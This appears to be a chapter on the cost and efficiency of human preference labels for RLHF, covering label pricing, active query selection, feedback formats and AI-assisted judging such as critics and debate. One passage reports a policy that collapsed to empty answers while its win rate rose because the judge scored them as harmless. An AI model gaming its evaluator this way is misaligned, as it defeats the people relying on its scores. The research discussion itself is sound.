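*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a lab buys preference labels from an outside company. The lab first has to find a supplier with available annotators. Suppliers favour large budgets and well-known customers, so a new customer may have to wait, although suppliers often discount the first batches to win business. The two sides then agree on many pages of instructions covering priorities and difficult cases. For high-demand subjects such as mathematics and programming, the lab has to book annotators weeks ahead and can't easily postpone if the model isn't ready.

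In Lambert's example, a contract worth about $500,000 runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. At $10 per comparison, that would buy 50,000 comparisons. The buyer uses the first deliveries mainly to find out where judges misread the instructions or the instructions were wrong, and throws much of this data away. If the first two of six equal deliveries are useless, the remaining 33,000 or so comparisons effectively cost $15 each.

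The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. To do that, it must train on each delivery as it arrives, measure the result and tell the supplier what to change, all within days. A team without a working training pipeline can't do this, and it keeps paying for comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used to train a final model. *Lecture 8* calls a contract of this size typical, while the book calls it one of the smaller ones. Lambert's account draws on his experience as a buyer, and few other buyers have described theirs in public.

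### Why labels lose value

Delay raises the cost of each useful label because the policy keeps changing. Suppose people label 100,000 random pairs of answers from a policy at $1.30 each, for a total of $130,000. Training then improves the policy until every answer is as good as the best tenth of its old ones. Only about one old pair in a hundred (1/10 × 1/10) compares two answers of that standard, so about 1,000 of the labels are still relevant to the new policy. Each of those labels has effectively cost about $130, while labeling a pair of new answers would cost $1.30.

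The other 99,000 labels still have some value because the reward model generalises from them. But they mostly train it to tell poor answers from decent ones, and the policy no longer gives poor answers. They also don't cover any new behaviours the policy has developed.

Laboratories therefore buy labels in rounds and train the model between rounds. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, reports five rounds of preference training for Meta's Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron in 2024. It also describes a failed attempt at the AI company Hugging Face to train one model on comparisons of another model's answers. That attempt involved a single small contract, and Lambert's textbook describes the need for fresh labels as poorly documented. How fast labels lose value probably depends on how much each round changes the policy.

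Answers that people write themselves stay useful for longer. Developers use them at the start of training to teach a model that can't yet follow instructions, so it doesn't matter which policy is current, and there is less pressure to buy them quickly.

### How large the known datasets are

Llama 2, released in 2023, is the best-known early case of buying human feedback on a large scale. Meta collected its preference labels in 14 stages. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats an estimate from Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, that the labels cost around $8 million. For Llama 3.1, Lambert guessed $10 million to $20 million or more for the final model alone. Both figures come from outside Meta, and the second rests partly on rumour.

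Public datasets are much smaller. The largest recent ones that people labelled for training come from Nvidia's HelpSteer project, whose third version has a little over 40,000 comparisons. At three judgements per comparison, that is at least 120,000 judgements, which would cost $156,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' crowdwork price. The actual cost was probably higher, because many of the judges were specialists. Chatbot Arena has released 33,000 comparisons from unpaid visitors. By contrast, Liu and colleagues mention a private collection of 2.4 million pairs used for the InternLM2-Reward series of reward models.

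Secrecy makes collecting feedback more expensive for new teams, because they can't learn from other teams' mistakes. Suppliers' standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, and as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

### From cheap comparisons to expert work

The companies that supply human data have grown quickly. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* quotes a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, one of the oldest, took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) puts the 2025 valuation of Surge AI, which also hires professionals to train models, at $25 billion. Mercor, founded in 2023, was worth $10 billion in October 2025. Thirteen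 months later, its chief executive announced a $750 million investment at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to figures from The Information relayed by 茄子. These companies could cut their orders or hire judges directly. Meta had already suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July.

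Demand has moved towards professionals because models now handle most of what an untrained judge can check. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Much of the expert work is part-time. Staton reports that Mercor paid about 30,000 people roughly $2 million a day, which at $95 an hour is an average of 42 minutes each per day. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, so most of them can't be doing paid work on any given day.

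Businesses still pay for ordinary comparisons, though increasingly to test models. Lambert reports that Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell evaluations to businesses.

These revenues cover preference labels, written answers, tests of finished models and the simulated workplaces in which agents practise, so none of them measures spending on labels alone. In *A Stargate for Data*, the commentator willdepue estimates that AI developers spend a total of roughly $7 billion a year with data suppliers, but doesn't give a separate figure for labels.

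### The price of a useful bit

A price per label says little until it is set against how much the label tells the learner. Banerjee and colleagues had two people judge the same 50 pairs of answers for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of pairs when judging helpfulness and 60% when judging summaries. The earlier formula turns these rates into 0.49 and 0.15 bits per label. Dividing the price by the bits gives the cost of one bit:

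| Task and judge | Price per label | Agreement rate | Bits per label | Cost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, crowdworker | $1.30 | 80% | 0.49 | $2.64 |
| Harder task, crowdworker | $1.30 | 60% | 0.15 | $8.70 |
| Harder task, expert | $10 | 60% | 0.15 | $67 |

Lower agreement alone makes each bit of information 3.3 times as expensive. If the task also needs an expert at $10 a label, that multiplies the cost by another 7.7, to about 25 times the cost on the easier task.

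The agreement rates are rough estimates. The two judges were among the paper's authors, and with 50 pairs the true rate for summaries could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. A bit of information from a crowdworker would cost about $3.50 at 74%, but at 50% the labels would be random and carry no information.

Experts may agree more often than crowdworkers on the same hard task, but a $10 expert label still costs at least $10 per bit, because a comparison carries at most one bit. Labels from crowdworkers who agree 60% of the time cost less per bit than that. Even an expert who never erred would be cheaper per bit only if the crowdworkers' agreement fell below about 59%. By this measure, hiring more crowdworkers is nearly always better than hiring experts.

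AI developers hire experts despite the higher cost, probably because crowdworkers' mistakes on hard tasks aren't always random. If people who can't follow a medical argument all choose the more confident answer, their labels seem like good value because they agree, but buying more of them only reinforces the mistake, even at a cent each.

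## Can choosing better questions cut the number of labels?

When each comparison costs $10 or more, a developer has good reason to ask only questions whose answers the reward model can't already predict. Active query selection means choosing which comparisons to show people by how much each is expected to improve the model. The developer generates many more pairs than people will label, scores them all, has people label the best ones, trains on the answers and repeats the process. In simulations, the results range from saving no labels to cutting the number needed by a large factor, depending on how the developer scores the pairs and uses the labels.

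### Asking where plausible reward models disagree

A single reward model can't separate its own uncertainty from disagreement between people, so most methods use an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. Each model is a plausible account of what people want. Their predictions are similar on pairs that resemble ones people have already judged, and differ more on unfamiliar pairs.

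Suppose that model i gives a probability pᵢ that the judge will choose answer A over answer B. Let p̄ be the average of these probabilities and H the binary entropy used earlier. The main rules score a pair as follows:

- **Entropy:** H(p̄), the uncertainty in the average prediction.
- **Disagreement:** the variance of the predictions, which is the average of (pᵢ − p̄)².
- **Expected information gain:** H(p̄) minus the average of H(pᵢ). This is the earlier measure of a label's expected information, applied to the ensemble.

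The table applies all three to four pairs, using an ensemble of three models.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Entropy (bits) | Disagreement | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide split | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| Narrow split | 70% | 50% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| Lone dissenter | 99% | 99% | 70% | 0.49 | 0.019 | 0.14 |

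Entropy gives the first three pairs the same score, although a label on the toss-up would teach the learner nothing. Disagreement and information gain both rank the wide split highest. If the three models start with equal weights and the judge picks A, Bayes' rule makes each model's new weight proportional to the probability it gave A. The weights become 60%, 33% and 7%, and the uncertainty about which model is right falls from 1.58 bits to 1.23, which is the 0.35-bit gain in the table.

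The two rules score the lone dissenter differently. Its variance is lower than that of the narrow split, but a surprising answer would be very informative. If the judge picked B, which has an 11% chance under the average prediction, the third model's weight would rise to 94%. Variance is still a popular score because it is simple to compute and usually ranks the same pairs highest.

### Questions that no judge can settle

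Choosing pairs by entropy does more harm over many rounds, because labels on the toss-up never reduce its entropy and the learner can keep choosing it indefinitely. Rules based on disagreement or information gain stop choosing such a pair once the models have learned that people are evenly divided.

Some methods instead use the entropy of the policy's own output, which measures how much its answers to a prompt vary. If a policy is asked to name a colour of the rainbow and picks all seven equally often, its output entropy is 2.8 bits. If it gives the right answer to a mathematics problem 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the entropy is 0.97 bits. A method that selects the prompt with the higher entropy would send the judge the colour question, even though the judge has no reason to prefer red to green, and skip the mathematics problem, where a label could correct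 a mistake.

An ensemble can miss errors that all its members share. If they all learned from the same data that long answers are better, their scores for a long wrong answer will agree, and the system will never request a label for it.

### A mixed result in 2017

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models, sampled many pairs of clips and showed people the pairs on which predictions varied most between models. They called this a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information they would provide.

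The researchers then reran the robotics tasks and Atari games with synthetic labels, choosing pairs at random instead of by how much the reward models disagreed about them. In some tasks, selection by disagreement made the agent perform worse than random selection. This may be because reward models disagree most about strange behaviour, which the policy may soon abandon. Collecting all the labels at the start of training hurt performance more clearly than choosing pairs at random did, so getting labels on the agent's recent behaviour mattered more than selecting pairs by disagreement.

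### A tenfold saving with a simulated judge

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026) compared four ways of training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model. It used 200,000 prompts on subjects from writing to science, with one comparison per prompt.

| Algorithm | Source of the answers | Pair sent to the judge | Training |
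|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting policy | Random | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic RLHF | Policy from the previous round | Random | From the start again, every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | Two at random from sixteen answers | A small update every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | The most disputed pair among sixteen answers | A small update every 64 labels |

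Online training has a known weakness, in that the policy improves for a while and then suddenly gets much worse. Developers can stop early or train more slowly, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies cost performance. They changed the training signal instead. For an answer Y compared with Y′, the signal that makes Y more or less likely is normally p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that a judge would choose Y. They added a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge:

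signal = p − ½ + ε.

If p is 0.7, the better answer normally gets +0.20 and the worse one −0.20. With an ε of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, they get +0.25 and −0.15. Adding ε to both probably helps because pushing an answer down moves probability to answers nobody has sampled, some of them nonsense. Raising the total slightly keeps more probability on text the policy already writes.

Information-directed exploration adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. They share the same internal representation of the prompt and answer as input, so they increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. Training makes the members' predictions agree where there are labels, but the random networks keep the predictions different elsewhere. From the 120 possible pairs of sixteen answers, the algorithm sends the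 judge the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the ensemble.

For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which any judge would call a tie. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a judge's choice between them gives information about the right answer.

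Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. At the crowdwork price of $1.30 per label, that is less than $26,000 instead of $260,000. Earlier studies of active exploration had reported cutting the number of labels by a factor of two to five, on narrower sets of prompts.

Much of the gain came from online collection alone, since periodic and online RLHF did far better than offline RLHF while still choosing pairs at random. Asghari and colleagues give a multiple only for the combined gain, so choosing pairs accounts for less than the full factor of ten. Information-directed exploration also did better than online RLHF, which is the fair comparison for testing query selection. Its reward model had a more complex final stage, but the same change didn't help the other algorithms.

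A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied the labels in place of people. It scored both answers, converted the difference in scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, and picked the preferred answer at random according to that probability. This reproduces label noise, but not fatigue or systematic human errors that the reward model had not learned. The same model graded the final policies, so any change that raised its scores counted as an improvement. The paper also leaves out details that another team would need to reproduce the results.

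### Where the 1,000-fold figure comes from

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels collected their way would match a billion collected offline. The prediction comes from fitting a curve to each algorithm's win rate against the starting policy after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b).

The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and each tenfold increase in labels multiplies the remaining distance to 100% by 10^(−b). Let b₁ be the value of b for information-directed exploration and b₂ the value for offline RLHF. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match n labels chosen by information-directed exploration grows as n^(b₁/b₂). With information-directed exploration, 20,000 labels match 200,000 offline labels and one million match one billion, which implies that b₁/b₂ is about 2.2.

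The forecast is very sensitive to that ratio. From the same starting point, a ratio of 2 gives a 500-fold gain at a million labels, and a ratio of 1.5 gives a 71-fold gain. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the 1,000-fold saving is a guess about the shape of two curves. The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the forecast extends one curve to five times the available data and the other to 5,000 times. The formula also assumes that both methods keep approaching a 100% win rate. If offline RLHF levelled off first, no number of offline labels would match the other method, and the multiple would be meaningless.

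### When random pairs do just as well

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported almost the opposite in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, on four policies with about 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. They collected all labels online, about 10,000 per run, and varied only how the algorithm chose the pairs.

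Their selection rule first keeps the prompts with the highest output entropy. From the answers to those prompts, it then takes the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. DPO defines this reward as β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained policy to the starting one, averaged over three runs. Skywork and Beaver are reward models used as judges.

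| Task | Judge | Policy | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Following instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |

Random pairs had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. Selection also took longer, at 181 seconds for each cycle of querying and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs.

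Oh and colleagues found that selecting pairs helped where training was prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver as the judge, its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 9.6 percentage points with random pairs but did not fall with selected pairs. In one such collapse, the policy's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to empty strings, yet its win rate rose above 70%, presumably because the judge scored empty answers as harmless.

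Even this benefit is uncertain. One failed run out of three would produce about the same 9.6-point drop and wide spread, and one failure could easily be due to chance. On the instruction-following task, the pattern reversed for a Llama policy with a weak judge: selected pairs lowered the score by 9.4 points, while random pairs did not lower it. With Skywork as the judge, two other policies lost more than 9 points on average under both methods.

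The twentyfold increase in computing time matters less when people supply the labels. If a graphics processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost 19 cents. That is far more than the fraction of a cent an AI model's label costs, but much less than $1.30 for a human label or $10 for an expert's. Slow selection would be worth paying for if it saved one human label in five, but it didn't save any in these tests.

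### Why the two studies differ

The results differ partly because the studies used different baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to labels collected once from the starting policy, whereas Oh and colleagues drew their random pairs from the current policy, so their baseline already benefited from online collection. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because information-directed exploration also outperformed online RLHF with random pairs.

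A separate reward model also helps the policy learn more from each good question. For every labelled pair, the algorithm of Asghari and colleagues uses the reward model's predictions to train the policy on three unlabelled pairs, one for the same prompt and two for a new one. What the reward model learns from a label therefore helps train the policy on other answers too, whereas DPO trains the policy only on the labelled pair. When Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a reward model, it did somewhat better than offline RLHF but fell well short of their online version with one.

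DPO can't be the whole explanation, though. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used an ensemble to choose the pairs and trained policies on the labels with DPO. For each prompt, it collected answers from 30 open models and had an AI judge compare one pair. The best rules chose pairs of answers that might differ greatly in quality. One, for example, draws two plausible reward functions from the ensemble, then pairs the answer that scores highest under one with the answer that scores lowest under the other. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from standard methods with as little as a sixth of the labels.

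The selection rule is therefore probably the more important difference. Output entropy favours prompts with many acceptable answers, as in the rainbow example. A large implicit gap then means the policy already ranks one of the two answers far above the other. In DPO, when the judge agrees with the policy, the size of the correction is proportional to 1 − σ(gap). This factor is 0.5 at a gap of zero and 0.018 at a gap of 4, so the correction is about a twenty-eighth as large. Melikidze and colleagues also looked for large gaps, but took them from a separate ensemble. The policy had not yet learned those differences, so it could still learn from the labels.

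Choosing the pair with the greatest uncertainty, whatever its predicted quality, did worse than their large-gap rules, which complicates the case for asking only about uncertain pairs. In DPO, a label trains the policy directly, so it gives the policy an example to imitate as well as showing which response is preferred. A clear contrast between good and bad makes a better example. The best pairs for DPO may therefore differ from the best pairs for fitting a reward model.

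Noise in the judge explains little of the difference between the two results. Selection helped Asghari and colleagues even though their judge chose at random according to its probabilities. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, random pairs beat pairs selected by the entropy rule even when GPT-5 was the judge. The number of labels could matter more, because the advantage of information-directed exploration grew as labels accumulated, and Oh and colleagues stopped at about 10,000. They tested only one selection rule and no policy above 7 billion parameters, so their result is good evidence against that rule and weaker evidence against selection in general.

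Neither study contradicts the square-root-of-log law, which covers only pairs chosen blindly. The law doesn't cover online collection, even when the pairs are random, because earlier labels have changed the policy that writes the answers. An answer four standard deviations better than the starting policy's average is extremely rare, but if training raised the average by three standard deviations and left the spread unchanged, about one answer in six would be that good. Training can do this only because good answers share features, so labels on some answers help improve others. Both sets of pairs in Oh and colleagues' experiments had this advantage, so the law doesn't predict which set should do better.

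### What theory guarantees

Proofs about query selection usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as length or accuracy, and that people follow the Bradley-Terry model. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, leaving out logarithmic factors, a learner can find a policy within ε of the best after a number of comparisons of order

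κd³/ε².

Halving the permitted shortfall ε therefore requires four times as many labels, and doubling the number of features requires eight times as many. The factor κ accounts for how little lopsided comparisons reveal about the size of the reward gap. It equals 1/[σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))], where Δ is the largest possible reward gap, so it is 9.5 for a gap of 2 and 57 for a gap of 4.

This bound holds even without careful choice of questions. To reduce the number of labels further, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues collect a batch of trajectory pairs and pick the most useful with a classical method called D-optimal design. The method records how past pairs differed in each feature in a matrix V, and adds whichever pair most increases its determinant. Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and V starts as the identity matrix. After ten comparisons of answers that differ by one unit in length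 alone, the determinant is 11. Another such pair would raise it to 12, while a pair that differs by one unit in accuracy alone would raise it to 22. The algorithm stops selecting pairs once the determinant is as large as it would be if people had labelled every pair in the batch once.

In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version performed best and used far fewer queries, though the labels were synthetic. Such savings aren't guaranteed for every task, because they depend on the batch containing redundant pairs. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in the worst case, keeping the learner's total losses near the theoretical minimum requires the number of queries to grow in proportion to the number of training rounds.

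*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar matrix to give the policy a bonus for producing comparisons unlike past ones. In the example, a pair that differs in accuracy would earn about 3.3 times the bonus of one more pair that differs in length. The features come from a language model's internal representation, and the paper's bound on losses is tighter when the collected comparisons cover those features well.

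Covering every feature may still be wasteful if the goal is only to identify the better answer in each pair. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the learner should consider where the range of possible reward gaps lies as well as how wide it is. If the gap for one pair is between 1 and 5, the better answer is already clear, but if the gap for another is between −0.3 and 0.5, it isn't, even though the range is narrower. Their algorithm allocates labels to reduce the largest ratio of standard error to reward gap across all pairs. They prove that it needs close to the minimum number of labels for the given set of pairs, up to a factor that depends on the largest gap.

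That guarantee is for getting every pair right, which isn't quite what a developer wants. A learner that tries to identify the winner of every close pair could use most of its labels on differences that barely affect the policy.

*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) studies how to find the best of several language models for each prompt. Its method samples pairs of models in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one model beats the other, so it picks an even match 2.8 times as often as one with 90–10 odds. Like entropy, this score stays high for a true tie however many labels the learner has. The method still found the best models with fewer comparisons than uniform sampling on three sets of chatbot evaluation data.

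Roy and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an expected shortfall that shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. Better questions can lower the shortfall by some factor, but in the worst case halving it still takes four times as many labels. The 1,000-fold forecast depends on more than a fixed factor, because its advantage keeps growing with the number of labels. The forecast doesn't strictly contradict the proof, since the proof covers choosing from a fixed list of models, while an online policy keeps writing new answers. But the theory gives no reason to expect an advantage that grows without limit.

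Badly chosen questions can be worse than random ones. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse algorithms that favour answers whose advantage over some reference answer is uncertain. In their example, one answer is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. If the early comparisons miss the good answer, the algorithm treats the other two as possibly much better and starts producing only those. It then compares those two with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the good one.

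Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, this can continue for about exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the algorithm considers possible and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If r_max is 1 and β is 0.05, that is about 240 million comparisons. They instead compare an answer from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, which removes the exponential delay in a simplified setting with a single prompt. Asghari and colleagues score the pair itself, which also avoids asking about one difference to learn about another.

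### The missing test with people

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people label pairs chosen by disagreement, but they used only synthetic labels to compare those pairs with random ones. The later training experiments used programs or AI models as judges. Metcalf and colleagues used human labels to compare ways of choosing pairs, but they sorted the pairs after people had judged them, which a learner trying to reduce the number of labels can't do.

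Selection could be more or less useful with human judges than in simulation. A learner that avoids pairs of near-identical answers, such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", spares people pointless questions. But if it favours long or technical answers that are hard to compare, people will make more mistakes. Each label would then carry less information, which could cancel much of the benefit.

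The learner could also choose who answers. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that give each annotator a separate noise level, so the value of a question depends on the person answering as well as the pair being compared. According to the review, methods for calculating this value often rely on approximations that researchers have not fully studied for deep neural networks.

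A direct test would be fairly cheap. A team could collect 10,000 random pairs and 10,000 high-disagreement pairs online, train one policy on each set of human labels, and ask other people to compare the two policies' outputs. At $1.30 per label, the training labels would cost $26,000. The team would also need some random pairs for evaluation, because a reward model's accuracy on deliberately difficult questions doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on ordinary ones.

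## How can each human answer be made to go further?

Even a well-chosen comparison gives the learner at most one bit of information, although the judge may have spent ten minutes on it. A developer can get more from that time by asking the judge for more than a choice, or by helping the judge choose correctly. The reward model can also learn part of what it needs from free data, so paid judges have less to teach it.

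### Rankings and graded choices

A judge can put four responses in 24 different orders, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. Picking only the best of the four carries at most 2 bits, and a single comparison between two responses carries at most 1. A ranking takes longer than a single comparison, but not 4.6 times as long, because the judge reads each response once and uses it in several decisions. The table is based on assumed times of one minute to read a response and ten seconds to decide between two. The judge is also assumed to sort as efficiently as possible, which takes at most five decisions for four responses and 19 for nine.

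| Responses ranked | Maximum bits | Pairs in the ranking | Minutes | Maximum bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 18.5 | 36 | 12.2 | 1.52 |

With two-second video clips, deciding takes most of the time, so ranking has a smaller advantage.

Mistakes reduce all these figures. If each decision has a 16% error rate, the five decisions behind a ranking of four carry at most 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 bits. The true figure is probably lower, because neighbours in a ranking are close in quality and hard to tell apart. One misreading also does more damage than in a single comparison, since a judge who misses a false claim in the worst response and ranks it first gets three of the six pairs wrong.

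For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Nine responses give 36 pairs, but these carry only about half a bit each because many of them follow from the others. If A beats B and B beats C, the choice between A and C adds no information. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as separate labels, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Training on all the pairs from one prompt in a single step prevented the overfitting.

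Judges can also record how strongly they prefer a response. Bai and colleagues used an eight-point scale with no middle point for ties, which could carry up to 3 bits. But Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that they, like other teams, reduced the answer to a binary label before training the reward model. The strength is most useful for lopsided pairs, whose binary labels reveal little about the size of the gap. Meta kept some of this information for Llama 2 by putting a margin m, larger for stronger preferences, into the logistic loss:

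loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

With a reward gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if m is 0 and 0.31 if m is 1, so training pushes the two scores further apart when the preference is strong. But judges may use the scale differently, so one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

### Marks, comments and corrections

A preference between two ten-sentence answers doesn't show which sentence decided it. If a judge instead marks every sentence true or false, the marks show which sentences the policy needs to change. When one sentence in ten is false on average, the marks on one answer carry up to 4.7 bits. However, the judge has to check every sentence, including those that made no difference to the choice.

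Written comments can explain a fault as well as locate it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes an automated step that turned evaluators' comments on 1,000 comparisons into checklists. The step removed vague praise, such as "The response is perfectly helpful", and points on which evaluators contradicted each other, leaving an average of 4.37 specific points per comparison.

Detailed comments are expensive, though. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of a piece of code, usually a short one. At $95 an hour, the average for Mercor's contractors, each critique would cost about $79.

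The workflow in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) also produces a correction from each comment. Annotators criticise a model's caption for a video, and the model uses the criticism to write the final caption. A comment that names an error without explaining how to fix it won't produce a good caption, so annotators have a reason to be specific. The developer gets the comment, a caption for the policy to imitate, and a preference pair in which the final caption is preferred to the original.

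In control tasks, a person can correct a robot's movements or demonstrate better ones. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared these formats with preferences in ten simulated environments, from running robots to driving on a motorway. A program supplied six types of feedback:

- a rating of one clip from 1 to 10
- a comparison of two clips
- a demonstration by an expert policy
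- a correction, meaning a better version of a given clip
- a description, which gave a value to a group of similar situations and actions
- a comparison of two such groups

A separate reward model learned from each type of feedback, using a dataset built from 10,000 clips or groups. Across the environments, other types matched or beat comparisons of clips. The two types based on descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Noise in the feedback reduced performance more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. Averaging the reward models for all six types matched the best single type for one running robot, but did no better than the average type for a walking robot.

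The simulation probably favours descriptions, because each one contained the average true reward of a group of similar moments, which people could rarely supply. Metz and colleagues also gave each type of feedback a similar number of items rather than a similar amount of human time. A person can compare two clips in seconds, while a demonstration requires someone who can do the task. The results are good evidence that reward models can learn from many formats, but they don't show which format is most useful per hour of human work.

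### Showing judges evidence or verdicts

Giving human judges help is meant to reduce their errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. For the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest, the researchers showed different parts of its work to different groups of people.

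Only showing people the search results and quotations raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% for people working alone to 73.3%. By the earlier formula, that raises the information in one judgement from 0.11 to 0.16 bits, an increase of almost half. The quotations helped when the assistant's verdict, which these people didn't see, was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict scored about 85% when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, so their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve.

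Judges who copy the same model's verdicts all repeat its mistakes. The assistant was right about 60.5% of these sentences, so judges who always accepted its verdict would always agree with each other but be wrong about 39.5% of the sentences. A developer who gives judges this kind of help therefore can't use their agreement rate to check whether the help worked.

The benefit also faded with practice. By a later round, the accuracy of unaided judges from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer helped judges on the difficult sentences, and showing judges everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

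Results are more encouraging when reviewers check explicit requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed claims that courts decide without hearing from the defendant. An AI assistant made the reviewers more accurate and efficient. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes.

Results in code review are similar. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of other models' answers. Programmers who started from its critiques found more of the serious problems than programmers working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

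CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that a first labeller had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, people agreed that the problem was serious 24% of the time. Without a critique, a second labeller gave one of these answers a rating low enough to indicate a serious problem only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether labels made with a critic's help train a better policy, and they warn that critics could add consistent biases.

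### Arguing both sides

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. The hope is that each copy will expose the other's false claims, so the judge doesn't have to trust either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on unfamiliar topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false belief about their topic.

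Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but only to 57.6%, when guessing between the two statements would give 50%. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, so the margin of error is about ten points either way and 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. A label with that accuracy provides less than 0.02 bits of information. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other didn't help.

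Asking judges how confident they were takes a few seconds and proved valuable. In the pooled results, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold, but together they carry more information than the full set does when confidence is ignored (about 0.05 versus 0.04 bits per judgement collected).

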